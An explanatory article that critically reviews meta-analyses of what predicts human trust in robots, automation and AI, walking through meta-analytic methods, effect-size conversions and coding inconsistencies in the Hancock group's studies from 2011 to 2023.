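# Performance as the strongest predictor of trust in robots, automation and AI

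## What the claim says and how to read the numbers

Several meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies, have led to the claim that how well a machine does its task predicts people's trust in it better than the machine's appearance or personality, the traits of the user, or the setting. Psychologists and engineers have studied trust in machines since the 1980s, at first often with simulated industrial plants and later with robots, automated cars and artificial intelligence (AI). In this research, an antecedent of trust is anything that a study measures or manipulates as a possible influence on it. The claim about performance goes back to *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), which pooled the available studies of robots and concluded that performance had the "greatest current association with trust".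 *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) applied the approach to automation in general. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021) updated the robot results, and *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) covered AI.

Designers cite the claim because it concerns something they control. They cannot choose the personality of a robot's operator, but they can, within the limits of the technology, make the robot fail less often. Hancock and colleagues drew the same lesson and cited the example of SWORD, a combat-support robot. It went to Iraq in 2007 in working order, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it.

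For a regulator, the claim appeals more because performance can be measured. A rule can cap a false-alarm rate and an inspector can test it, which is hard to do for a pleasant manner. If trust closely follows performance, a rule that secures good performance also helps make the public's trust deserved. The work has at least reached policy advisers. The website of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, carries a slide presentation that draws on the AI meta-analysis.

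### Trust and reliance

Hancock's team adopted the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter because someone with nothing at stake, or with a free and instant way to check every output, has little need to trust the agent.

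Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or leaving the machine in charge. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine lead to an attitude towards it, which is trust, then to an intention and finally to an action, but the process can fail at any step. An operator may believe that an automatic controller is accurate, trust it and intend to switch it on, yet still run the process by hand because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Hoff and Bashir (2015), who reviewed 127 experiments on trust in automation, also found that the conditions of use can affect how closely trust and reliance are related. A finding about trust is therefore only indirect evidence about reliance. The 2011 meta-analysis rested almost entirely on questionnaires that people filled in once, after dealing with a robot, so its ranking concerns the trust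 people reported.

People can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its navigation system too much. When the system malfunctioned, they did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes better machines from worse ones. A strong effect of performance on trust is therefore partly good news about users, because it means they trust better machines more than worse ones.

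### Sorting the antecedents

The meta-analyses sort the predictors of trust into machine, human and context factors, and then divide the machine factors into two groups.

| Category | What it covers | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Performance factors (machine) | How well the machine does its task | Reliability; rate of false alarms |
| Attribute factors (machine) | Features other than how well it works | Anthropomorphism (human-like features); personality |
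| Human factors | Characteristics of the user | Expertise; general propensity to trust |
| Contextual factors ("environmental" in the earlier papers) | The task, the team and the setting | Task complexity; culture |

Some antecedents don't fit the table well. Transparency, the open sharing of information about what a system is doing, looks like an attribute because it seems to be a design feature, but it can also improve the results that the user and the system achieve together. For example, a display that shows when the system is unsure helps the user catch its errors. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) surveys trust models and lists transparency twice, once among the characteristics of the technology and once as a dimension of perceived trustworthiness, an idea from research on trust between people.

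Workload also falls into different categories in different papers. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), the Army's longer account of the 2011 study, lists the operator's workload as a human factor, while *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) treats workload as part of the situation. The Army report also codes a robot's speed of movement as performance, although a slow robot is not necessarily more reliable, and it puts communication under the environment, although how a robot communicates also depends on its design. When a category has only a handful of studies, one such decision can change its average.

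There is a deeper objection to separating performance from attributes. In Hoff and Bashir's model, as McGrath and colleagues summarise it, appearance and communication style affect trust only to the extent that users take them as signs of how well the system performs. A fluent voice, for example, may raise trust by making a machine seem competent. Researchers therefore need to distinguish actual performance from perceived ability, the user's own rating of the machine's competence. The two can differ widely, so a study cannot use one as a measure of the other.

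### How a meta-analysis pools studies

The procedure has two stages, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, set out in the handbook that Cochrane publishes for reviews of medical treatments. The analyst first expresses each study's result as an effect on a common scale. The second step is a weighted average of those effects:

pooled effect = Σ(Wᵢ × Yᵢ) / ΣWᵢ

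Here Yᵢ is the effect in study i and Wᵢ is its weight, usually 1/SEᵢ². The standard error, SEᵢ, measures how imprecise the study's estimate is. Large studies have small standard errors, so they count for more. In an invented example, if one study has an effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, and a second has an effect of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.20, their weights are 100 and 25. The pooled effect is (20 + 15)/125 = 0.28, which is much closer to the larger study's 0.20 than the simple average of 0.40 is. The 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of uncertainty about the pooled effect, runs from about 0.10 to 0.46.

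That interval accounts only for sampling error, which arises because each study draws a limited sample of people, and another sample would have given a somewhat different result. Sampling error shrinks as studies include more people. But the true effect may also differ between studies. For example, a rescue robot that drops its load and a chatbot that gets a date wrong may affect trust to different degrees. Larger samples don't remove this between-study variance.

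A fixed-effect analysis, like the one above, computes its interval as if every study were estimating a single true effect. A random-effects analysis adds the between-study variance, τ², to each study's variance before weighting. If τ² in the example is 0.04, the same data give weights of only 20 and 12.5, the pooled effect rises to 0.35, and the interval widens to between 0.01 and 0.70. The choice of analysis matters a good deal when there are few studies, and it bears on whether performance is securely ahead of the other antecedents of trust. Deeks and colleagues add that a small set of studies gives a poor estimate of τ².

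Even a random-effects confidence interval describes only the average effect. With enough studies, it can become very narrow while the true effects still vary widely, but readers often mistake it for a measure of that variation. A prediction interval is closer to what they want because it estimates the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would fall. Suppose the average effect is 0.50 and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.30. About 95% of them then lie between −0.09 and 1.09, so a few settings would show no effect or a slightly negative one. Variation this wide is a real concern in the trust literature, where the correlations between reliability and trust that Hancock and colleagues coded for their 2011 meta-analysis run from −0.44 to +0.57.

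### Correlations and differences between groups

Studies of trust report effects in two main forms. One is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to +1 and indicates how closely two measures rise and fall together, such as people's ratings of a robot's reliability and of their trust in it. The square of r is the share of the variance in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so an r of 0.30 corresponds to 9%.

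Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' mean trust scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. If people rate their trust in a reliable robot at 5.0 out of 7 and in an unreliable one at 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d is 0.50. Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples, which make d slightly too large. With ten people in each group, the correction turns a d of 0.50 into a g of 0.48; with hundreds, it makes almost no difference. Hancock and colleagues treated an r of 0.25 or a d of 0.50 as medium, and an r of 0.40 or a d of 0.80 as large.

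To put a correlation on the scale of d, analysts commonly use

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.30 this gives 0.60/√0.91, or about 0.63. According to *A Simple, Interpretable Conversion from Pearson's Correlation*, the formula's derivation applies to an antecedent with two values, such as a robot that is present or absent, and not to one that varies continuously, such as a rating. Metsämuuronen (2026), in *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d*, warns that the formula can also give badly misleading results when the groups differ in size. In the more general relation r = d/√(d² + 1/(pq)), where p and q are the shares of people in the two groups, a d of 0.63 gives an r of 0.30 when the groups are equal, but only 0.19 when one group holds a tenth of the people. The right conversion also depends on the study's design, as Pustejovsky (2014) showed in *Converting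 from d to r to z* for controlled experiments and for studies that compare only people at the extremes of a scale.

Correlations and experimental effects measure different things, even when a formula converts them to the same scale. A correlation between perceived reliability and trust shows that the two go together, but not why. People may trust the robot because they find it reliable, they may call it reliable because they already trust it, or a general liking for technology may raise both ratings. An experiment that randomly assigns people to a reliable or an unreliable robot shows whether reliability affects trust, because only the robot's behaviour differs systematically between the groups.

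The effect size in an experiment depends partly on how large a difference in performance the experimenter chooses to test. An experimenter who compares a robot that is right 60% of the time with one that never errs will probably find a larger d than one who compares 85% with 90%, even if users respond to errors in the same way in both studies. Correlations similarly depend on how much reliability varies within a study. If everyone uses equally reliable machines, actual reliability cannot correlate with trust, however much it matters to them.

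### Three meanings of "strongest predictor"

In its plainest sense, "strongest predictor" means the factor with the largest average effect on trust. The meta-analyses rank their categories this way, by pooling the effects within each category, such as performance or attributes, and comparing the averages. The ranking therefore depends on which studies exist and how much the experimenters varied each factor. If researchers have tested reliability with drastic failures and appearance with small changes to a robot's face, performance will rank higher partly for that reason.

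The phrase can also refer to the antecedent that explains the most variance in trust across the actual population of people and machines. This depends on how common a condition is as well as on the size of its effect, so the order can reverse. Suppose that one machine in twenty is faulty and that a fault lowers trust by a full standard deviation (d = 1). Because the groups are so unequal, r is only about 0.21, and faults explain 4.5% of the variance in trust. A design feature that half of all machines have would explain more, 5.9%, even if its effect were half as large.

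Designers tend to take "strongest" to mean the most effective thing to change. For performance to be strongest in this sense, there must be evidence that it causes trust and room to improve it at an affordable cost. Hancock and colleagues report an association in their abstract, but in their discussion they shift to this sense and infer that "manipulating different aspects of the robot's performance influences trust the most". The averages alone don't support that inference. A company whose system already gives the right answer 99 times in 100 can improve its performance only slightly, and a warmer voice might raise users' trust ratings more and for less money. Kaplan and colleagues found that some of the factors that influence trust in AI have "no bearing on AI performance", and they suggest that designers can use their findings to raise or lower trust as required. Designers who use such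 factors to raise trust without improving accuracy may leave users trusting the system more than it deserves.

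## The 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots

Hancock and colleagues, from two American universities and the US Army Research Laboratory, made one of the first attempts to measure how strongly different factors influence trust in robots. Earlier reviews had discussed these factors only in words. The team's longer Army report lists all 116 effects behind the averages, so readers can trace each average to the studies that produced it.

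### How the team found and sorted the studies

The team searched psychology and engineering databases, Army technical reports and Google Scholar for work on robots and trust. They checked reference lists, asked experts from the military, industry and universities what the search had missed, and then searched again with 21 more terms, such as "false alarm", "proximity" and "culture".

The meta-analysis included studies that measured trust as an outcome of an experimental manipulation, concerned trust in a robot, had participants see or interact with the robot (physical or virtual), and reported enough data to calculate an effect size. The second condition ruled out studies of decision aids, which recommend an answer to the user, because robots, unlike decision aids, can move about and act on their surroundings.

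According to the journal article, the search produced 29 empirical papers published between 1996 and 2010. Ten of them supplied 69 correlations and 11 supplied 47 experimental effects, with some papers supplying both. In the Army report, Hancock and colleagues instead start with 168 papers, drop 78 that concern trust in something other than a robot and 42 that are not empirical, and then reject 29 empirical papers, mostly because they did not measure trust as an outcome. That leaves 19. The number 29 therefore refers to the papers collected in the journal article but to the empirical papers rejected in the Army report. The reference lists mark only 18 papers as included. These discrepancies don't change the averages, but they do show how few studies there were.

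The team sorted the effects into performance, attribute, human and environmental factors. If a study varied several factors, they coded each one separately. They weighted the effects by the inverse of their variance and analysed correlations separately from experiments.

### The correlations

| Category | Studies (k) | People | Mean r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 10 | 1,228 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
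| Robot factors | 8 | 882 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.31 |
| Performance | 5 | 607 | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| Attributes | 5 | 686 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 |
| Human factors | 7 | 727 | 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Environmental factors | 4 | 645 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |

Performance predicts trust much more strongly than attributes, human factors or the environment, and its interval doesn't overlap with theirs. The results for performance also vary most across studies. Sampling error accounts for only about 3% of the variation among the performance effects. Under the rule of thumb cited in the paper, it should account for at least 75% before one treats a set of effects as consistent.

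The text of Hancock and colleagues' paper does not quite match its table. They write that the intervals for human and environmental factors both include zero, and they conclude that neither is strongly associated with trust, but in the table the environmental interval starts at 0.02 and the human one at exactly 0.00. The overall correlation of 0.26 is also odd, because it is higher than the averages for the robot, the human and the environment. If the team had averaged the same effects with the same weights, the overall figure would have to lie between those averages. The overall experimental effect has the same problem, and the authors give no explanation.

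The 0.34 for performance comes from 19 correlations in five papers, two of which are not about robots. Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) studied how task load and trust in automation affect the detection of deception, and their paper supplied five correlations between 0.48 and 0.69. Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1998) collected pilots' opinions of cockpit automation, and their paper supplied the highest correlation, 0.86. The team's own criteria should have excluded both papers. The Army report lists the Biros paper among both the excluded studies of automation and the included studies.

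These six correlations are the highest in the performance category. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) supplied 11 of the other 13, and two further papers supplied one each. The 13 range from −0.44 to 0.31, and their simple average is zero. The averages for the three papers are 0.03, −0.44 and 0.20, so no weighted average of them could come near 0.34. The correlational evidence that performance matters most for trust in robots therefore depends on two papers about other kinds of automation.

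The performance label also fits some of the entries only loosely. Four of the 19 correlations, including the 0.86, concern the level of automation, meaning how much the machine does without a person, and a highly automated machine can still perform badly. None of the 116 effects is labeled "false alarms" or "failure rate", although the authors give both as examples of performance factors.

The near-zero figure for attributes depends heavily on Ross, the source of 15 of its 22 correlations. Those 15 average about zero, while the averages for the other four papers are all positive and range from 0.12 to 0.73. Twelve of Ross's 15 are listed under "anthropomorphism", as if they described how human-like the robots were. But Ross had given participants a questionnaire about their tendency to see human qualities in things such as pets and gods, and two of the twelve values, −0.07 and −0.29, match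 correlations that Ross reports between scores on that questionnaire and trust. At least those two belong under human factors. If the other ten have the same origin, the low figure for attributes largely reflects users' personalities. Removing all twelve would leave ten attribute correlations with a simple average of 0.17.

For human factors, the team coded 17 correlations from seven papers, ranging from −0.52 to 0.77. Their simple average is 0.26, nearly three times the weighted figure of 0.09, so the estimate depends heavily on how the studies are weighted. The 11 environmental correlations mostly concern culture, communication and whether people see the robot as part of their group. They vary less, from −0.34 to 0.46, and their simple average of 0.11 agrees with the published figure.

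### The experiments

| Category | Studies (k) | People | Mean d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 11 | 1,567 | 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Robot factors | 8 | 1,119 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| Performance | 2 | 554 | 0.71 | not reported |
| Attributes | 8 | 1,119 | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Human factors | 2 | 202 | −0.02 | not reported |
| Environmental factors | 5 | 609 | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.71 |

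Performance is again the strongest predictor, but by a smaller margin, and the result is based on only two studies. One is Ross's dissertation, which Hancock co-supervised. Participants watched five-second video clips, supposedly from unmanned ground vehicles searching an office building, and reported whether each clip showed a terrorist, a bomb, an unconscious civilian or an empty room. An automated aid recommended an answer, which they were free to ignore. They were therefore rating a decision aid attached to a robot's camera, which makes the dissertation close to the kind of study the meta-analysis was meant to exclude.

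In one of the experiments, Ross gave 120 people an aid that was right between 75% and 99% of the time, without telling them how reliable it was, and had another 20 people work unaided. Trust rose with reliability, but the correlation was only 0.29, and people trusted only the 95% and 99% aids significantly more than the 75% aid. Reliance correlated more strongly with reliability, at 0.66. However, Ross measured reliance by how often people agreed with the aid, and a careful viewer who ignored the aid would still agree more often with an accurate one.

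The main experiment had 329 participants. All but a control group watched two video feeds, each with its own aid. Both aids were 95% reliable, both were 75% reliable, or there was one of each. Ross presented them as two human students, two robots of the same type or two robots of different types. On a nine-point scale, mean trust was 7.07 for a pair of reliable aids and 5.59 for a pair of unreliable ones, a difference of about one standard deviation. What people believed the aids to be made almost no difference, with means of 6.27 for humans, 6.21 for matching robots and 6.43 for different ones.

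This is probably the best support for the ranking in the meta-analysis, because Ross varied the machine's performance and its apparent nature in the same experiment, with the same task and the same measure of trust. But the manipulation of performance was much stronger. Ross had used the earlier experiment to pick two levels of reliability that produced a significant difference in trust. The less reliable aid did worse than the 82% that people achieved without help, and the other did considerably better. The apparent nature of the aids depended on a short passage in the instructions and a picture beside each recommendation, so it is unsurprising that reliability had the larger effect.

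The team coded nine experimental effects of reliability from this dissertation, ranging from −0.08 to 1.12 and averaging 0.71. They also took nine correlations for reliability from it, which average −0.02. These do not include Ross's own correlation of 0.29.

The second performance study, *Considering the bystander's perspective for indirect human-robot interaction* (Tsui, Desai and Yanco, 2010), is a two-page report on how bystanders see robots. The six effects that the meta-analysts coded as performance compare slow robot behaviour with fast. They range from −0.26 to 1.54 and average 0.74. People generally trusted the slower robots more, perhaps because a slow robot seems safer to someone standing near it. Without this study, the experimental estimate for performance would be based on a single dissertation.

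The attribute estimate draws on 20 effects from eight studies, and the effects differ widely by attribute. Three of the studies tested proximity and found that people trust a robot more when it is physically present than when they see it remotely. The four proximity effects run from 0.37 to 1.45, and their simple average is 0.97, higher than the 0.71 for performance. Other attributes lower the overall average. De Ruyter and colleagues (2005) found that people trusted a socially unintelligent robot more than a socially intelligent one. Some of the effects classified as "robot type" compare robots with humans rather than with other robots. Evers and colleagues (2008) found more trust in a robot than in a human partner, while Tsui's team found more trust in a human operator than in a robot acting without one. These results partly cancel in the average.

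In the two studies that tested both performance and attributes, performance had much larger effects. Ross's attribute effects average 0.06 and Tsui's average −0.27. In the six studies that tested attributes alone, the average is about 0.62, not much below the figure for performance. This could mean that performance has the larger effect whenever the two are compared directly, or that these two studies happened to test weak attributes. Neither tested proximity, the attribute with the most consistent effect. No third study tested both performance and attributes, so the question remains open.

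One study also raises the average for environmental factors. Rau, Li and Li (2009) found that Chinese participants trusted a robot much more than German participants did, an effect of 1.70. The effects in the other four studies average about 0.25.

The human estimate is the hardest to explain. It combines a study by Kidd (2003), who found no effect of the user's gender (+0.01), with one by Scopelliti, Giuliani and Fornara (2005), who found that young adults trusted robots more than older adults did (−0.88). The midpoint of those two effects is about −0.44, but the reported mean is −0.02, which would require the gender study to have about 97% of the weight. Since weights roughly follow sample size, the age study would then have had about seven of the 202 participants, which is hard to believe of a study that compared age groups. An error in the calculation or in the table is more likely.

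Even a correct average would be misleading, because the sign of such an effect is partly a matter of convention. The team counted cultural differences as positive both when Chinese participants trusted robots more than Germans did and when they trusted them less than Americans did. They counted the greater trust of young adults as negative, so a large effect of age practically disappeared from the ranking. Without the signs, the two human studies average about 0.45, almost the same as attributes and the environment at 0.47.

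### The two results on one scale

The usual conversion formula, which assumes groups of equal size, puts the experimental effects on the scale of the correlations.

| Category | r from correlational studies | d from experiments | d converted to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Human factors | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Environmental factors | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

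The correlational and experimental estimates are almost identical for performance but far apart for attributes. Performance therefore leads attributes by 0.31 in the correlational studies and by only 0.10 in the experiments. Attributes and the environment each have about two-thirds of the effect of performance in the experiments, so only the correlational results support calling attributes negligible.

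The two analyses' results for attributes differ partly because they cover different attributes. Proximity, which had large effects, appears only in the experiments. The correlations are mostly about anthropomorphism, and at least some of those concern the user.

The correlational and experimental results agree on performance, but the agreement seems largely accidental, so it strengthens the finding less than independent evidence normally would. The size of the correlational figure comes from studies of deception detection and cockpit automation, and the experimental figure comes from Ross's reliability levels and the speed of Tsui's robots. Only Ross's dissertation contributes to both, and its coded results are close to zero in one analysis and fairly large in the other.

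### The authors' cautions

Hancock and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They noted that an estimate from two studies may not be stable, though they added that both studies found a sizeable effect. They also warned that all the results came from a small literature and might change. Their 2021 update gave them a chance to check whether they had.

The 2011 meta-analysis found very little research on human factors such as training, self-confidence, the general propensity to trust and operators' awareness of their situation. The researchers say explicitly that this lack of evidence does not show that human factors have no effect, and they ask for more experiments rather than conclude that the user hardly matters. Their abstract is easier to misread because it refers to "little evidence for effects of human-related factors", which could mean either that studies had found no effects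 or that few studies had looked for them. The discussion makes clear that they meant the second.

Hancock and colleagues also worried about how the studies measured trust. In the Army report, they point out that none of the studies made people truly vulnerable to a robot. Participants stated their beliefs or acted in a simulation, and they call such data "only weakly diagnostic of what warfighters do in the real world". Soldiers whose lives depend on a robot might care more about its reliability than students watching video clips do, or they might be guided by its reputation before they ever saw it work. Besides SWORD, Hancock and colleagues knew of other military robots that had never left their boxes, often because they had a bad reputation or looked too complicated to operate.

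The practical lesson in both publications is that a robot's performance and its attributes are together the "primary drivers" of trust. This is also broader than the claim that later writers took from them, and it fits the experimental results better than a ranking with performance alone at the top.

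## The later meta-analyses from the same research group

Peter Hancock's group at the University of Central Florida and its partners published three more meta-analyses of trust in machines after 2011. They cover automation in general (2016), robots for a second time (2021) and AI (2023, first published online in 2021). All three keep the division into human, machine and contextual factors, and in all three, machine factors predict trust. The biggest change is that human factors also predict trust in each of the later analyses, whereas the 2011 team had found little evidence about them.

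### Automation in general

The work on automation began with a July 2014 Army Research Laboratory report, in which Schaefer and colleagues set out to compare trust in automation with the 2011 findings on robots. They reasoned that automation is a key part of what makes a robot, so studies of other automated systems could add to a small literature. Studies of cockpit automation and the detection of deception, which had been out of place in 2011, fit this wider scope.

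For their 2016 journal article, Schaefer and colleagues drew 164 pairwise effects from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16. Pairwise effects are differences between two groups, given here as g. The last column of the table gives g converted to a correlation, assuming equal group sizes.

| Category | Mean r | Mean g | g converted to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Automation factors | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
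| Human factors | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Environmental factors | too few effects | too few effects | – |

In the correlations, automation factors account for about 17% of the variance in trust and human factors for less than 3%. In the pairwise comparisons, the effect of automation factors is only 0.04 standard deviations larger than that of human factors. That is about a twentieth of a point on a seven-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 1.2.

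Part of the explanation may be that studies of human factors often compare groups that already exist, such as younger and older users, because researchers cannot randomly assign age or personality as they can a machine's reliability. These comparisons can make a modest relationship look large if the groups are far apart. If a trait correlates with trust at 0.16, the figure for human factors, and both are normally distributed, the quarter of people who score highest on the trait will differ in trust from the quarter who score lowest by about 0.41 standard deviations, which is not far from the 0.49 in the table. The two results for human factors may therefore describe much the same relationship, and neither shows that the trait causes the trust.

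The automation figures differ in the opposite direction. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.41 corresponds to a difference of about 0.90, well above the 0.53 from the pairwise comparisons. A general liking for a machine can inflate correlations between ratings, which could explain the gap. The pairwise comparisons may also have tested fairly small changes to the machines.

Neither figure shows how performance ranks, because the automation category also includes a machine's other features and the abstract does not report performance separately. If the two had equal weight, an average of 0.53 could come from 0.80 for performance and 0.26 for other features, or from the reverse. The 2016 averages therefore don't prove that reliability matters most, but they do support the narrower claim that, in correlational studies, trust is more closely related to the machine than to the person using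 it.

The overall g of 0.48 is lower than the averages for both automation and human factors, so it probably includes some smaller effects from outside those categories. These may be the environmental effects, which were too few to average separately. It is odd that a broader search found too few, since in 2011 the team had calculated environmental averages from four correlational and five experimental studies.

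The number of correlations also fell, from 69 to 63, although the number of studies behind them rose from 10 to 16. Schaefer and colleagues must therefore have dropped, combined or re-sorted some of the old correlations. The 2016 analysis is better read as a new sample with a wider scope than as the 2011 sample with more studies added.

### Robots for a second time

*Evolving Trust in Robots*, by Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, directly updates the 2011 analysis. The team included all the qualifying articles on trust in robots and compared the new results with the old. They concluded that the three broad categories held up and that many more individual factors now had a significant influence, meaning one that is hard to attribute to chance.

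The field had changed a good deal since 2011. The team cites articles on faulty robots, a humanoid robot's gaze, robots that give people health instructions and lights that signal what a robot is doing. These articles may not all have supplied data, but they cover a much wider range than the video-monitoring tasks and slow-moving robots behind the 2011 estimate for performance. One article from 2014 is about whether a robot's performance and behavioural style affect trust. Only two of the studies in the 2011 meta-analysis had tested performance and attributes together.

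The team also cites a 2004 article on how to handle dependent effect sizes, which arise when one study supplies several results from the same people. Such dependence was a serious problem in the 2011 meta-analysis because so many of the correlations came from Ross's dissertation.

Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, summarize the results as showing that robot-related factors again had more impact than human-related ones. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of how older adults evaluate socially assistive robots, describes the robot's attributes and performance as strong influences compared with human factors, but also lists the user's personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots as significant. Neither summary ranks performance above attributes.

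This is a notable change from 2011, when the mean correlation for attributes was 0.03. That figure, more than any other, made performance look like the only thing that mattered. If attributes now belong with performance among the strong influences, the near-zero correlation did not hold in the larger sample. The 2011 experiments had already suggested that attributes matter.

The new significance of human factors is harder to interpret, because significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. The 2011 correlation for human factors was 0.09, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.19. Four times as many similar studies would roughly halve the width of that interval, to between 0.04 and 0.14. Human factors would then be clearly significant, even though their correlation with trust was still 0.09. More factors can therefore become significant without the ranking changing.

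According to *Between Fear and Trust*, the new human factors include performance expectancy and satisfaction with the interaction. Both depend as much on the robot as on its user. Performance expectancy, a term from research on why people adopt technology, is a person's belief that a system will help them do something better. The belief is the user's, but it concerns what the machine can do, so it is close to perceived ability. Satisfaction also depends on performance, since few people will be satisfied with a robot that keeps dropping things. Counting such factors as human moves some of the influence of performance into the human category and makes the comparison between machine and user less informative.

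Culture has also changed category. In 2011 the team classed it as an environmental factor, and it had the largest effect in that category (1.70). The summary in *Between Fear and Trust* lists it as a user characteristic. Moving an effect that large would strengthen the human category considerably and weaken the environmental one, even if people responded to robots just as before.

Performance and attributes also become harder to separate as researchers study more social robots. Koren and colleagues studied stroke patients who exercised with instructions and feedback from either a humanoid robot or a computer. Such a robot works in the therapist's absence, and they argue that patients must trust it both as a therapeutic tool and as a social entity. An encouraging manner would be an attribute in a robot that searches buildings, but it is part of performance in a robot whose job is to keep a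 patient exercising.

Precise figures for the 2021 analysis are also available second-hand, but they should be treated with caution. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports that the analysis found correlations of 0.60 for performance and 0.45 for attributes, but gives its size as 69 studies with 7,769 people in one place and 142 studies with 7,458 people in another. The larger number of studies is the sum of six subcategories, so it may count some studies more than once. But double counting should also raise the number of people, and here that number is lower. The paper also gives a correlation of 0.22 for expertise in one passage, while its table gives 0.27 for the operator's abilities, which include expertise.

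In Kalluri's simulation, reliability has the strongest effect on trust and explains 35% of its variance. Kalluri used the figures attributed to the meta-analysis as targets for the model, so this result is not independent support for the ranking.

### Artificial intelligence

Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues studied trust in AI because nobody had yet done a meta-analysis of it. According to McGrath and colleagues, Kaplan's group thought that AI's complexity and ubiquity might make trust in it develop differently from trust in more predictable automation or in robots with a fixed role. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, they took data from 65 articles. They divided human factors into abilities and characteristics, and AI factors into performance and attributes. For context, they examined the task. They also checked whether results differed between chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and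 algorithms without a body.

Hancock (2021), in *Trust in AI*, a talk to the National Academies, lists the six conditions for including a study:

- It had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or in conference proceedings.
- At least one analysis had to treat trust in AI as the outcome.
- It had to report enough statistics to calculate an effect size.
- Its participants could not come from a vulnerable population, such as medical patients or people under 18.
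- It had to be available in English.
- Its data could enter the analysis only once.

A dissertation like Ross's would not qualify on its own under the first condition. This prevents one unpublished source from dominating the analysis, but it also leaves the analysis more exposed to journals' tendency to favour positive results. Excluding patients and minors limits how widely the findings apply. A sick person taking advice from a diagnostic system has far more at stake than a typical volunteer, and may weigh the system's accuracy and manner differently.

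Kaplan and colleagues found that all the categories they examined were significant predictors of trust, as were many individual antecedents. They name two of these antecedents in their abstract, reliability (a performance factor) and anthropomorphism (an attribute). The finding for anthropomorphism conflicts with the 2011 correlations, in which it had seemed to make almost no difference. However, at least some of those correlations described the users, not the robots.

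McGrath and colleagues give a fuller list of factors. They report that among technological factors, performance, reliability, anthropomorphism, human-centred language and the perception that a system behaves transparently played a large role. Among human factors, competence, expertise, culture and gender had a particularly strong influence, and among contextual factors, the length of the team relationship and the level of risk stood out. *Trust in AI* (2024), a survey of the field, adds the AI's personality and reputation. It also reports that higher risk was associated with lower trust, and notes that another study found no significant effect of gender.

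These lists show which factors matter, but they don't rank performance above attributes or give the size of any difference. Hancock's talk comes closest to a ranking when it describes reliability as still "critical" in trust in AI, but a critical factor isn't necessarily the strongest. On the same slide he asks how to establish objective levels of reliability. An engineer can count false alarms, but a chatbot's error rate on open-ended questions depends on which questions people ask and who marks the answers. Without an agreed measure, researchers can easily end up correlating trust with users' impressions of reliability.

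Hancock, one of the meta-analysts, also called rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare", and named human-AI teaming and contextual effects as perhaps the areas most in need of study. The significant result for context therefore comes from research he considered especially thin. He added that more studies were needed to stabilise the results.

Hancock's diagram of the AI findings has another limitation as a ranking. Factors in bold were significant in pairwise comparisons and those in italics were significant in correlations, so a factor can be included on the basis of either kind of evidence. A designer who wants to know what will raise trust needs to know which kind supports each factor.

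A single ranking is also unlikely to fit all AI. McGrath and colleagues take the meta-analyses as evidence that the factors behind trust differ between technologies. They suggest, for example, that human-like features could affect trust in a robot more than trust in an algorithm without a body. An average across cars, chatbots and plain algorithms could then describe none of them well. The chatbots in the sample also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released eighteen months after the article appeared online in May 2021.

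However the factors rank, the AI results rule out the strongest version of the performance claim, that people's trust depends only on how well a system works. Hancock warned that the group's model could help to increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems". If only performance mattered, the makers of such a system would have to make it work well before anyone trusted it. Because anthropomorphism also matters, they could gain trust more easily by making the system seem more human.

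### The same scheme applied to trust between people

The group later applied its categories to a much larger literature, on trust between people. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) gathered 338 works published between 1974 and 2018, with 2,125 correlations and 60 experimental effects. In this version of the scheme, the person who trusts replaces the user, and the person who is trusted replaces the machine. This makes it possible to check whether performance is the strongest predictor only for trust in machines or wherever the group applies its scheme.

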